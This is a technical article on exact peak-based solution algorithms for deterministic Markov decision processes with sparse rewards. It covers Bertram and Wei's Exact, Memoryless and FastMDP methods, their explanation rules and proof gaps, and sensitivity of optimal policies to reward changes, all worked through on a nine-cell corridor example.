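3. Discard any baseline or combined peak that is lower than the current value of a neighbouring state, because the agent would do better to move on than to stay there.
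4. Select the highest candidate, and remove the other candidates that use the same source.
5. Spread the selected peak over all the states, and keep the new value wherever it is larger than the old one. Then go back to step 2, and stop when there are no candidates left.

The corridor takes three passes, with these values after each one:

| Selected peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
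| B, baseline, 63.16 | 27.19 | 30.21 | 33.56 | 37.29 | 41.44 | 46.04 | 51.16 | 56.84 | 63.16 |
| A, baseline, 52.63 | 52.63 | 47.37 | 42.63 | 38.37 | 41.44 | 46.04 | 51.16 | 56.84 | 63.16 |
| C, delta, 48.04 | 52.63 | 47.37 | 42.63 | 38.91 | 43.24 | 48.04 | 51.16 | 56.84 | 63.16 |

B comes first because it has the highest baseline peak. In the second pass, A could be a baseline peak of 52.63 or a delta peak of 37.19, the value of collecting A once and then walking the length of the corridor to B. The baseline is higher, so an agent at A should stay there. The same pass discards C's baseline peak of 10.53 because the neighbouring cell 6 is already worth 51.16. The third pass adds C's delta peak, which raises the values of cells 3, 4 and 5 and changes the best move in cell 3 from left to right. The last row is the optimal value function, which value iteration approaches over many sweeps.

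The first selection is safe because the state with the highest value in the whole problem must be the top of a baseline or combined peak. No other state has a higher value, so the agent can step off it and straight back on forever, by the argument about reversible moves.

Delta peaks are harder to rank because their heights depend on which peaks the algorithm has already selected. Exact ranks each one by its own height or the value of its best neighbour, whichever is larger. Suppose the corridor contained only B, a reward of 1 in cell 5 and a reward of 6 in cell 4. The delta peaks would be 47.04 in cell 5 and 47.44 in cell 4. Exact selects cell 5 first because its neighbour, cell 6, is worth 51.16, and cell 4 then gets its correct value of 48.34. Selecting the higher peak first would fix cell 4 at 47.44, which leaves out the reward the agent collects in cell 5 on its way to B.

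A program that follows the published pseudocode exactly can stop its loop too early. The printed loop ends once no baseline or combined peaks remain, even if there are still delta peaks to add. In the corridor, that happens after the second pass, so C would never enter the list and the agent would go left from cell 3. In the accompanying explanation, the loop continues until it has used up all the possible peaks, which gives the right answer.

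Bertram and colleagues also prove that the optimal value of each state is the largest that any combination of peaks can give it. The proof doesn't cover whether selecting peaks one at a time always finds that combination. Their evidence for the selection order comes from tests on grids of random size, with rewards in anywhere from one cell to all of them, where they checked the solutions against value iteration.

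### Memoryless: keeping only the list

Exact updates every state in each pass, although the next pass looks up only the rewarded states and their neighbours. Bertram and Wei (2018) therefore dropped the table in *Memoryless Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*. Their algorithm, Memoryless, selects peaks the same way but stores only a list of them. When it needs a state's value, it multiplies each peak's height by γ once for every step between the peak and the state, then takes the largest result. For a combined peak, it uses two heights, one for each rewarded cell.

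For the corridor, the output is a list of three entries: B in cell 8 (63.16), A in cell 0 (52.63) and C in cell 5 (48.04).

A companion procedure uses the list to move the agent, by computing the values of the neighbouring states and choosing the highest. In cell 3, it compares cell 2, whose value of 42.63 comes from A, with cell 4, whose value of 43.24 comes from C. The agent moves right and repeats the calculation in cell 4, without ever needing the values of cells 0 and 1.

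In *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*, Bertram and Wei use this list to avoid computing a table of values for every state. The list still encodes the whole value function, so anyone could recover the table by computing the values one state at a time. Unlike the tree search of Kearns and colleagues, the list provides a solution for every start state at once. For an open grid with a million cells and three reward sources, it would have three entries.

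### Costs and timing experiments

Write R for the number of sources, A for the number of actions and S for the number of states. The published upper bounds are:

| Algorithm | Time grows at most with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | R² × A² × S | S + R × A |
| Memoryless | R³ × A² | R × A |

Neither bound contains the discount factor. Value iteration, by contrast, needs far more sweeps as γ approaches 1. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 can take about 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 690 at 0.99 and 6,900 at 0.999.

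Bertram and colleagues compared Exact with value iteration by varying the number of reward sources on a 50 by 50 grid, then the grid size with five sources, and then the discount factor with five sources on the 50 by 50 grid. They generated 1,000 random arrangements of rewards for each setting. Value iteration became much slower as the grid grew and as the discount factor rose, while Exact slowed only a little with grid size and not at all with the discount factor. Adding sources slowed Exact but not value iteration, and they expected value iteration to become the faster method with enough sources. The two methods gave the same values to within value iteration's small stopping tolerance.

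Bertram and Wei repeated the three experiments with Memoryless added, using only 10 random arrangements per setting. Memoryless's running time did not depend on the size of the grid. With few sources it was about as fast as Exact, but beyond a certain number of sources it became slower than both Exact and value iteration.

That last result differs from what the bounds suggest because the bound for Exact is loose. Memoryless has the lower bound in every case, since there are never more sources than states. But the bound for Exact multiplies the time spent updating the table by the time spent on the other work in a pass, even though the algorithm does these one after the other and the times only add. Memoryless goes through the list again for each value it looks up, and with many sources this takes longer than reading the value from a table.

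Both sets of tests ran in ordinary Python on a gaming laptop and compared the peak methods only with plain value iteration. Bertram and colleagues mention faster methods in their review of earlier work, including one that solves deterministic problems with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, but they left comparisons with other kinds of algorithm for later. The experiments therefore show that the peak methods can be much faster than value iteration when rewards are few, but not that they are the fastest way to solve such problems.

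### Where the advantage disappears

The speed of both algorithms depends on computing distances in constant time. On an open grid this is easy, since the distance between two cells is the number of columns between them plus the number of rows. In a maze the program has to search for the shortest path, and Bertram and colleagues leave open whether the search would take more time than the method saves.

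Bertram and colleagues suggest computing the distances in advance, which works because the layout doesn't change. But the storage needed then depends on the number of states again. A maze with a million cells and five sources needs five million stored distances, five times as many numbers as the table of values the list was meant to replace. If the rewards can also move, as they would like to allow, the program needs distances to every place where a reward might appear.

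The method also loses its advantage when many states have rewards. If every state does, the list is as long as the table, and both time bounds grow with the cube of the number of states. Such problems are common, because designers often add a small penalty for every step.

Penalties cause a related difficulty. In a process that never ends, adding the same amount to every state's reward can remove them without changing the optimal policy. If cell 4 of the corridor carried a penalty of 5, adding 6 everywhere would make all the rewards positive, but there would then be nine sources instead of three rewards and a penalty.

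### FastMDP: problems that end, and penalties

Later versions of the method, called FastMDP, steer simulated aircraft. *An Efficient Algorithm for Multiple-Pursuer-Multiple-Evader Pursuit/Evasion Game* (Bertram and Wei, 2019) extended it from a flat grid to continuous three-dimensional space, with up to ten aircraft on each side. The program simulates each available control input for a short time, computes the value of the position the aircraft would reach, and chooses the input with the highest value. This works in continuous space because the program can compute the value of any position from the list of peaks, without a table that would need infinitely many entries.

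An aircraft's journey ends when it lands, so Bertram, Wei and Zambreno (2022), in *A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance*, adapted the theory to problems that stop at the first positive reward. The formulas are simpler because the agent can't return to a reward or collect one on the way to another. There are no combined or delta peaks, and a reward r at distance d is worth γᵈ × r. The value of a state is the largest of these amounts, and Bertram and colleagues prove that this formula is exact when all the rewards are positive.

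The distance to a peak must be measured along a path the agent can travel. If each reward in the corridor ended the process, the correct choice from cell 4 would be A, worth 6.56. B would appear to be worth 7.87, but an agent heading for it would have to stop at C, which is worth 1.80 from cell 4. The problem rarely arises for an aircraft in open air, because it can fly around a single point.

Penalties are harder to include. In open space a penalty at a single point has almost no effect on the values around it, because the agent simply avoids that point. An aircraft needs to keep well away from others, so FastMDP surrounds each penalty with a "risk well", which is deepest at the centre, fades with distance in the same way as a peak, and stops at a fixed radius. Bertram (2020), in *A new solution for Markov Decision Processes and its aerospace applications*, a doctoral thesis, is the source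 that the 2022 paper cites for this idea. The program then computes

V(s) = (highest positive peak at s) − (deepest risk well at s)

The 2022 paper describes this as only an approximation to the true value function. In the corridor, for example, suppose cell 4 has a penalty of 5 and a risk well that covers the neighbouring cells. The well lowers the value of cell 5 from 48.04 to 43.54, but the true value is unchanged because an agent in cell 5 goes right and never enters cell 4. Because the method takes only the deepest well, it also treats two aircraft in the same place as no more dangerous than one.

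The wells can also have their own discount factors. Bertram, Zambreno and Wei (2020) explain this in *Scalable FastMDP for Pre-departure Airspace Reservation and Strategic De-conflict*, which adapts the method to graphics processors so that it can plan a flight around 2,000 to 3,000 others. Taye, Valenti and colleagues (2023) use the same formula for up to 32 aircraft in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*, with a discount factor of 0.999 for the destination and 0.97 for other aircraft. A standard Markov decision process has a single discount factor, so the result of using several is better understood as a score for each position than as an expected reward.

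Bertram, Zambreno and Wei (2023), in *Efficient Unmanned Aerial Systems Navigation with Collision Avoidance in Dense Urban Environments*, prove that when a problem contains only penalties, the best plan is to stay out of a penalised region or, if already inside, to leave by the shortest route, incurring the penalty at each step until then. The proofs don't cover problems with both penalties and a goal, which is the kind an aircraft faces.

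The same paper addresses the need for a distance formula that is quick to compute. The simulated drones flew among New York skyscrapers, where the straight-line distance to a destination is a poor guide to the length of the route. The researchers therefore computed a map of the routes between 330 building outlines in advance, which took about five hours. The map gave each drone a series of nearby waypoints, and FastMDP only had to get the drone to the next one without a collision. The researchers judged FastMDP the best overall of the four methods they tried in the most realistic setting, but they could not get the published software for one rival, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), to handle buildings.

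The 2022 study also used ORCA for comparison, a geometric method that rules out any velocity that might lead to a collision and does not use a Markov decision process. The other comparison method was Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. Bertram and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds in a simulation of air taxis. Up to 10,000 aircraft took off over about 33 simulated hours, and random noise disturbed their speed and heading. The study counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 150 metres of each other.

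FastMDP had fewer near collisions than ORCA, and almost as few as a tree search that was told in advance what every other aircraft would do. Without that information, the tree search did much worse. FastMDP also ran 4.7 times as fast as ORCA and 5.2 times as fast as the fully informed tree search, though somewhat fewer aircraft reached their destinations per hour. ORCA did not finish its runs within the computing cluster's time limit.

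The researchers chose FastMDP's settings after 34 trial runs in the same simulation, which probably helped its performance. The trials also show how far the method had moved from exact planning. With a correct value function, an agent should choose the action that leads to the best reachable state. That rule did clearly worse in the trials than averaging the values of all the positions an action might lead to, so the researchers used the average.

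## Reading the destination and the collected rewards from the peaks

A list of peaks gives the value of any state. To explain why the agent goes right from cell 3, we also need to read from the list where the agent is heading and what it will collect on the way. In *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*, Bertram and Wei give rules for doing this for a single start state, and a formula for the percentage of that state's value that comes from each collected reward.

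Bertram and Wei describe this as the first work they know of that traces a policy directly to its rewards in this way, although Khan and colleagues had traced policies to rewards through visit counts nine years earlier. Bertram and Wei support their rules with proofs, drawings of value curves and a coloured map. They did not test the explanations on users, so the case for the rules depends on the proofs, which have gaps. In the nine-cell corridor, the rules give the wrong destination only from cell 3, where the agent starts.

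### Dominant peaks and their regions

Along the optimal path from cell 3, the value rises with every step until the agent reaches cell 8, where the agent starts moving back and forth. Bertram and Wei treat every optimal path as a climb like this and argue that it must end at a baseline or combined peak, because the agent collects the reward at a delta peak once and moves on. The peak where the climb ends is the dominant peak of the start state.

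State values do not always rise steadily along the optimal path. If C's reward were 8 instead of 2, cell 5 would have a value of 54.04, higher than cell 4 (48.64) or cell 6 (51.16), and the agent would still walk through it to B. This contradicts Bertram and Wei's argument that a delta peak can never be a local maximum, which is a state at least as valuable as each of its neighbours. It is therefore safer to define the dominant peak as the one where the optimal path ends up circling, even if the path crosses a lower local maximum first.

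Under this definition, finding the dominant peak requires following the path. Bertram and Wei instead compute the value that each baseline and combined peak gives the start state, and choose the peak with the highest value. They leave out the delta peaks because the agent never settles at one. In the corridor, that leaves only A and B to compare.

Repeating the comparison for every state produces a map. Bertram and Wei call the set of states with the same dominant peak that peak's region of dominance, and their drawing shows a grid divided into three coloured regions. In the corridor, the border between the regions of A and B lies where the two peaks give the same value. If x is the distance from A, this is where

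0.9ˣ × 52.63 = 0.9⁸⁻ˣ × 63.16,

so x is about 3.13. The border is slightly to the left of the middle because B's peak is 20 per cent higher than A's. At a discount factor of 0.99, distance would matter so little that the agent would go to B from every cell, including cell 0.

If two peaks give a state the same value, Bertram and Wei call them co-dominant. The destination then depends on how the program breaks ties, and their analysis covers only programs that always break them the same way.

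### The collection rule and the contribution formula

The agent may collect other rewards on its way to the dominant peak. Under Bertram and Wei's rule, it collects the reward at a delta peak if that peak is worth more at the start state than the dominant peak, and skips it if the delta peak is worth less.

The height of a delta peak already includes the value of going on to another peak. In cell 4, B's peak is worth 41.44 and C's is worth 43.24, so the agent should pass through C on its way to B. In cell 6, B's peak is worth 51.16 and C's is worth only 43.24, so the agent should go directly to B. Reaching C from there would mean turning back.

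To divide the value among the collected rewards, Bertram and Wei sort their peaks by value at the start state, from v₁, the highest, down to vₖ, and add a zero at the end. The relative contribution of the i-th peak is

(vᵢ − vᵢ₊₁) / V(start), with vₖ₊₁ = 0.

In cell 4, C contributes (43.24 − 41.44)/43.24, or 4.2 per cent, and B contributes the remaining 95.8 per cent. Bertram and Wei intend the percentage to measure how strongly each reward influences the policy in that state. The differences always add up to v₁, which equals the start state's value if the list includes that state's highest peak. The percentages can therefore add up to 100 even if the list of collected rewards is wrong.

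### The wrong destination from cell 3

The table shows what each of the three peaks is worth in every cell, followed by the destination according to the rule and the actual destination.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 52.63 | 47.37 | 42.63 | 38.37 | 34.53 | 31.08 | 27.97 | 25.17 | 22.66 |
| B, baseline | 27.19 | 30.21 | 33.56 | 37.29 | 41.44 | 46.04 | 51.16 | 56.84 | 63.16 |
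| C, delta | 28.37 | 31.52 | 35.02 | 38.91 | 43.24 | 48.04 | 43.24 | 38.91 | 35.02 |
| Destination by the rule | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Actual destination | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |

In cell 3, A is the highest of the baseline and combined peaks, at 38.37, so the rule makes it dominant. C's delta peak is higher, at 38.91, so according to this explanation the agent collects C and then ends up at A. The contribution formula attributes 1.4 per cent of the value to C and 98.6 per cent to A.

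In fact it collects C and ends at B without ever visiting A. The plan described in the explanation is also a bad one, because collecting C and then turning back for A is worth 26.79, far less than the 38.91 that the percentages are supposed to split up.

The mistake comes from the paper's proof that the agent always reaches the dominant peak (Theorem 3). Bertram and Wei consider a step along the optimal path that brings the agent closer to the dominant peak. The value from that peak grows by a factor of 1/γ, and the value from any other peak grows by at most the same factor, so the dominant peak remains dominant. They repeat the argument until the agent arrives.

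This would work if every step of the optimal path brought the agent closer to the dominant peak, but they assume this without proof. From cell 3, the optimal step leads away from A. A's value falls from 38.37 to 34.53 while B's rises from 37.29 to 41.44, so one step later the same rule gives B as the destination.

In their proof of the collection rule, Bertram and Wei recognise that a delta peak can draw the agent away from the direct path to the dominant peak, but they assume that the agent will still go on to the dominant peak afterwards. However, C's delta peak gets its height from B, so an agent attracted by it has to continue to B.

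The error is easy to miss because Bertram and Wei use "dominant" in more than one sense. They first define the dominant peak as the one the optimal path leads to, which is B from cell 3. Later they call a peak dominant if it has the highest value at the start state among a set of peaks. For cell 3, that peak is C if the set includes delta peaks and A if it doesn't.

If delta peaks are included, the missing assumption holds, because an optimal path can always go straight to the highest peak of any kind. But the proof then shows only that the agent reaches C, not where it goes next.

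The regions have a similar problem. Bertram and Wei remark that an agent can collect only the rewards in the region where it starts. This is true if the regions show actual destinations, since every state on an optimal path leads to the same destination. Their rule, though, puts cell 3 in A's region and C in B's, so the remark contradicts the collection rule on whether an agent starting in cell 3 can collect C.

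The rule gives the right destination if there is only one place to settle. It is also right if no delta peak is worth more at the start than the highest baseline or combined peak, because the agent can then go straight to that peak. The error in cell 3 can occur only when there are two places to settle and a small reward lies on the way to the one that would otherwise be the worse choice. C moves the true border between the regions from 3.13 to 2.93, and cell 3 lies between those two positions.

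In the later version for aircraft, which has no delta peaks, Bertram and colleagues still use the term "dominant reward" for the positive reward that contributes most to a position's value. If there are no penalties, the dominant reward correctly identifies the destination.

### Two rewards on different routes

Knowing the destination is not enough to make the collection rule reliable. Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid, where it must move to a neighbouring cell at every step. It receives 10 at (4,4), 1.2 at (4,0) and 1 at (0,4), and the discount factor is again 0.9. The peaks are:

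| Reward | Kind of peak | Height | Steps from start | Value at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at (4,4) | baseline | 52.63 | 8 | 22.66 |
| 1.2 at (4,0) | delta | 35.73 | 4 | 23.44 |
| 1 at (0,4) | delta | 35.53 | 4 | 23.31 |

The agent can settle only at the reward of 10, so that is its destination. Both delta peaks are higher than 22.66, so by the rule the agent should collect both small rewards.

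The agent collects the 1.2, skips the 1 and reaches the 10 after eight steps. Each small reward lies on one of the shortest routes to the 10, but they are in opposite corners of the square and no shortest route passes through both. The quickest route that collects both before finishing at the 10 takes 16 steps and is worth at most 15.13, which is less than the agent gets by skipping the 1.

The rule compares each delta peak with the dominant peak separately. This shows that either small reward would be worth collecting if the other were absent, but not that the agent can collect both on the same trip. Bertram and Wei's proof considers only the delta peak with the highest value at the start, but the theorem covers every delta peak above the dominant one.

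The contribution formula makes the explanation worse. The differences are 0.13 for the reward of 1.2, 0.66 for the reward of 1 and 22.66 for the reward of 10. The formula therefore attributes 2.8 per cent of the value to the reward of 1, which the agent never collects. This is five times the share it attributes to the reward of 1.2, which the agent does collect.

### Following the links between peaks

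Recording where each delta peak got its height fixes both mistakes. The algorithm of Bertram and colleagues already has to find the peak that a delta peak builds on to compute the height. But in the published pseudocode for Memoryless, Bertram and Wei keep only the highest value and not which peak produced it.

Keeping that information gives each delta peak a link to the peak the agent should visit next. The procedure for a start state is then:

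1. Compute the value that every peak on the list gives the start state, and choose the highest, whatever its kind.
2. If it is a delta peak, the agent collects its reward once. Follow the link to the next peak and repeat this step.
3. If it is a baseline or combined peak, stop. This is the dominant peak, and the agent collects its reward or rewards forever.

In the corridor, C has a link to B, while A and B have none. The highest peak in cell 3 is C, at 38.91, so an agent there collects C once and then B forever, which is the correct behavior.

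On the grid, both delta peaks have links to the reward of 10. The procedure starts from the 1.2, whose peak is the highest at 23.44, and follows its link to the 10. It leaves out the 1 because no link leads there. If the start state were near (0,4), the procedure could begin at the 1 and would leave out the 1.2.

The procedure works because the links describe a route that earns the optimal value of the start state. The highest peak gives this value, and the agent can obtain it by walking straight to that peak, collecting its reward and continuing to the next. No shortest path between two of these peaks passes through another reward, because the agent would then collect more than the optimal value. If several routes are equally good, the procedure gives one of them.

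The links can't form a loop, because each one leads to a peak that the algorithm selected earlier. With R reward sources, the procedure needs the values of at most R peaks and then follows at most R − 1 links. The list needs one extra entry per delta peak, which the algorithm can store without searching again, so the upper bounds on the computation needed to build the list don't change.

Bertram and Wei's companion procedure could also find the agent's route by comparing the neighbouring states at every step, but it takes longer the further the agent has to go. On a grid with a million cells, a path between opposite corners takes 1,998 steps. With three peaks and up to four neighbours to compare at each step, the procedure can require nearly 24,000 calculations of a peak's value. The links require three such calculations and at most two further look-ups.

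A program can map the regions correctly by first following the links once from every peak and recording where they end. The highest peak in each state then determines that state's region. In the corridor, the highest peak is A in cells 0 to 2, C in cells 3 to 5 and B in cells 6 to 8. C's link leads to B, so B's region runs from cell 3 to cell 8.

The procedure relies on the heights in the list being correct, so it works only where the peak algorithms do.

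### Contribution and received value

Even with a corrected list of collected rewards, the percentages measure marginal gain rather than received value, because the contribution formula subtracts the value of one plan from the value of another.

The formula and the received value agree in simple cases. If B replaces A as the dominant peak in cell 3, the formula assigns C a value of 38.91 − 37.29 = 1.62, or 4.2 per cent. C's received value is also 1.62, because C lies on the direct route to B and collecting it causes no delay. Bertram and Wei illustrate their formula with a drawing of a delta peak that adds to a baseline peak in this way.

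The figures differ when the agent makes a detour. On a grid, a single reward never justifies a detour, because a detour takes at least two extra steps, and two steps are enough to step off a reward and back on to collect it again. If the reward were worth that delay once, it would be worth it every time, and the agent would stay there and keep collecting it. But two rewards together can justify a detour.

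Suppose the agent starts at (0,0) and receives 10 at (4,0), 5 at (1,1) and 5 at (3,1). Walking straight to the 10 takes four steps and is worth 34.53. Going through both smaller rewards on the way to the 10 takes six steps and is worth 35.30, so the agent should take the detour.

| Reward | Value of its peak at start | Contribution by the formula | Received value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at (1,1) | 35.30 | 0.77 (2.2%) | 4.05 (11.5%) |
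| 5 at (3,1) | 31.25 | excluded by the rule | 3.28 (9.3%) |
| 10 at (4,0) | 34.53 | 34.53 (97.8%) | 27.97 (79.2%) |

The collection rule leaves out the second 5, at (3,1), because its peak has a lower value at the start than the 10's peak. The second 5's peak gives the value of going to (3,1) without first collecting the 5 at (1,1), and a detour for only one 5 isn't worthwhile. The links give the right route, from (1,1) to (3,1) and then to (4,0).

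The formula gives 0.77, which is the agent's net gain from the whole detour. The agent receives 7.33 from the two smaller rewards but loses 6.56 by reaching the reward of 10 two steps later. The net gain is useful for deciding whether to block the detour, but the received values are better for tracing where the agent's reward comes from. By that measure, the two smaller rewards make up 21 per cent of the total.

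Giving the formula the correct list makes its percentages harder to interpret. The formula sorts the peaks by their value at the start, so the 5 at (3,1) comes last and is compared with zero. It then attributes 31.25, or 89 per cent of the value, to that 5, which the agent collects only once, and 9 per cent to the 10, which the agent collects forever.

The links also give the received values. A reward that the agent collects once contributes its size times γⁿ, where n is the number of steps walked so far, and the final peak contributes its height times γⁿ. For cell 3, this gives 1.62 for C and 37.29 for B, the same values that the visit counts give.

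Bertram and Wei's original percentages for cell 3 contain one useful number, the 0.55 they assign to C, which is the margin by which going right beats going left. The other 38.37 is the value of going to A, the plan the agent rejects.

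## How value and policy respond when a reward changes

A list of received values takes the rewards as fixed. A modeller who is unsure whether source A's reward is really 10, or who can choose its size, also needs to know how changing it would affect the agent's value and first step. Sensitivity analysis varies the rewards and tracks how the solution changes. In the corridor, raising A's reward by 1.4 per cent would make the agent go left from cell 3, although A currently contributes nothing to the value the agent receives there.

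### The derivative of the optimal value is a visit count

For a fixed policy π, the value of a start state is the sum of N(s) × r(s). The discounted visit counts N(s) do not depend on the rewards, so this value is a linear function of them. In the corridor the agent has a choice of two moves in seven of the nine cells, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies that always make the same move in the same cell. The optimal value is the value of the best of them:

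V(start) = max over π of Σ N_π(s) × r(s).

Including policies that choose at random does not raise this maximum. According to a proposition in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), their visit counts are weighted averages of the counts of non-random policies, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

The largest of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, which means that its graph consists of straight pieces and bends only upwards. Along each piece one policy stays optimal, and the slope is that policy's visit count:

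∂V(start)/∂r(s) = N(s), counted under the optimal policy.

The value of cell 3 has a derivative of 3.11 with respect to B's reward, 0.81 with respect to C's and 0 with respect to A's. Raising B's reward from 12 to 12.1 therefore adds 0.31 to the value, and raising A's from 10 to 10.1 adds nothing.

The derivative has no second term, even though the optimal policy also depends on the rewards. Along a straight piece the policy doesn't change, and where two pieces meet the old and new policies have the same value, so the value doesn't jump when the policy switches.

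Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, prove a more general version for rewards that depend smoothly on parameters. Except at a negligible set of parameter values, the derivative of Q solves an equation like Bellman's, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. The derivative for B is the value the optimal policy would have if cell 8 gave a reward of 1 and every other cell gave 0. When a source's reward is a weight times a fixed pattern, such as a price times the fuel burned at each step, the derivative with respect to the weight is the expected discounted total of the pattern, as *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out.

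Economists would call the derivative a shadow price. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the optimal values. Each constraint has a "dual variable" that measures how much the optimum would change if the constraint moved by one unit. Here the rewards set the positions of the constraints, and the dual variables are the discounted visit counts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives this formulation, with the counts rescaled to sum to one.

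Multiplying each derivative by the size of its reward gives the received value again, so the derivative also leaves A out.

### What happens at the kinks

The bends are easiest to see when only C's reward changes. The table gives the optimal value from cell 3 for every c ≥ 0, where c is the size of C's reward.

| Size of C's reward | What the agent does | Value from cell 3 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
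| below 1.33 | goes left and stays next to A | 38.37 | 0 |
| 1.33 to 10.80 | collects C once, stays next to B | 37.29 + 0.81c | 0.81 |
| above 10.80 | stays next to C | 4.26c | 4.26 |

Each slope is C's discounted visit count under the policy in that row. The graph can only bend upwards, so the slopes never decrease as the reward rises. Raising a reward therefore never makes an optimal agent visit its source less.

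When C is exactly 1.33, going left and going right have the same value, and the derivative does not exist. Raising C adds 0.81 per point, while lowering it leaves the value unchanged because the agent can go to A instead. In general, the value rises with a reward at a rate equal to the largest visit count among the tied optimal policies, and falls with it at a rate equal to the smallest. Neu and Szepesvári handle such points with subdifferentials, which are sets of slopes. The set for C at 1.33 contains every number from 0 to 0.81.

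The agent's first step, right from cell 3, is the same on both sides of the kink at 10.80. Its plan changes in cell 6, where it turns back to C instead of continuing to B. A kink in the start state's value therefore means that the plan changes somewhere along the way, possibly well after the first action.

Arbitrary rewards rarely fall exactly on a kink. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, call a process non-degenerate if its optimal actions stay optimal under every sufficiently small change in the rewards, and show that "almost-all" processes have this property. They maximise average reward per step instead of discounted reward, but Neu and Szepesvári's result suggests the same for discounted problems. However, designers like round numbers and symmetrical layouts, which produce ties. The tie in cell 4 when both ends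 of the corridor have a reward of 10 and cell 5 has none is a kink of this kind.

Convexity also means that predictions based on the derivative never overestimate the value after a large reward change. If A rose from 10 to 12, the predicted change in value would be zero, but the agent would go to A and gain 7.13. If B fell from 12 to 8, the predicted loss would be 12.43, but the agent would go to A and lose only 0.55.

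### Switching thresholds

The size of a reward at which the optimal action in a state changes is its switching threshold there. To find it, take the margin between the preferred action and the best alternative, and let D be the source's visit count after the preferred action minus its count after the alternative. The margin changes by D for each point added to the reward, so it reaches zero at

threshold = current reward − margin/D.

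In cell 3 the margin is 0.5457. For A, D is 0 − 3.837, because the agent visits A only after going left, and the threshold is 10 + 0.5457/3.837 = 10.14. The same calculation for the other two sources gives:

| Source | Reward | Derivative of value | Switching threshold | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10.14 | +1.4% |
| B | 12 | 3.11 | 11.82 | −1.5% |
| C | 2 | 0.81 | 1.33 | −34% |

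The derivative ranks A last, but A needs the smallest change of the three to reverse the decision. The derivative of V uses only the visit counts of the route the agent takes, while the threshold uses the difference between two routes. C has the most room, since it could lose a third of its size before the agent turned left. (Removing a source entirely is a much larger change, which takes B and C past their thresholds and moves A further from its own.)

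The formula assumes that the agent's behavior after its first step stays the same when the reward changes, so it can miss a threshold. In cell 4, neither action leads the agent to visit A, so D is zero and the formula gives no threshold for A. But when A's reward rises above 10.14, the move in cell 3 changes, which changes the counts, and above 12.52 going left from cell 4 becomes optimal. A search for thresholds across a wide range of rewards therefore has to recompute the counts each time the policy changes in any cell.

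The two routes are worth nearly the same, so a small change in reward can change the optimal action, but choosing the wrong route would lose little value. If A's reward were really 10.2 and the agent still went right, it would lose only 0.22 of a possible 39.14.

### All the rewards under which a policy stays optimal

Each threshold applies to a change in one reward while the others stay fixed. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives a condition that describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to recover an unknown reward from observed behaviour, but the same condition shows how far known rewards can change together before the policy stops being optimal.

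A policy is optimal if and only if no change of action in a single state would improve on it. The current state pays r(s) whichever action the agent takes, so only the values of the next states matter:

Σ ( P(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, a) ) V_π(s′) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a.

The policy's values are themselves linear in the rewards, V_π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r. Substituting this gives the Ng–Russell inequality, here in nearly the notation that Komanduru and Honorio (2019) use in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

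(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every action a.

P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and the inequality must hold in every row. Each row corresponds to one state and compares the visit counts that follow the policy's action with those that follow a. With N states and k actions there are at most N × (k − 1) conditions, far fewer than the number of policies. The corridor has seven conditions, whereas a direct comparison would involve 128 policies.

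Write a, b and c for the rewards of A, B and C, with all the other cells still paying nothing. If none of the three is negative, the corridor's policy stays optimal exactly when

- 4.74a ≥ 3.11b + 0.81c (from cell 2, where the agent goes left),
- 3.45b + 0.90c ≥ 4.26a (from cell 3, where it goes right),
- 0.90b ≥ c (from cells 5 and 6, where it continues to B).

The remaining cells add no restrictions. Holding two of the rewards at their current sizes gives the range for the third:

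| Source | Range that preserves the whole policy | Cell that changes at the lower end | Cell that changes at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.22 to 10.14 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 11.82 to 14.72 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1.33 to 10.80 | 3 | 6 |

Each condition limits the possible reward functions to one side of a flat surface through the origin, and those that satisfy every condition form a cone. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number keeps it in the cone. Komanduru and Honorio point out that a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the conditions, since every policy is then optimal. A policy therefore fits many reward functions, which makes it hard to recover the right one from behaviour.

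### Ranges for uncertain rewards

Modellers often work with estimated rewards and want to know how large the errors can be before the policy stops being optimal. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, let each reward be a constant plus a weighted sum of uncertain parameters, so that one parameter can affect many states and actions. They write ρ for the list of proportional errors in the estimates, where an error of 0.1 means that the true value is 10 per cent higher than the estimate.

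One could treat this as a problem in parametric linear programming, the standard technique for following a linear programme's solution as its numbers change. Tan and Hartman work directly from the Bellman conditions instead. For every state and alternative action, they compute the margin m by which the policy's action wins at the estimated rewards, and a list g of the rates at which that margin changes with each error. The policy remains optimal as long as

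m + g·ρ ≥ 0 for every state and alternative action.

This is the Ng–Russell condition again, extended to rewards that depend on the action and centred on the current estimates. To find the range for one parameter, set the other errors to zero and take the nearest limit in each direction. (Anyone programming the published formula should note that it swaps plus and minus infinity for parameters with no limit on one side.)

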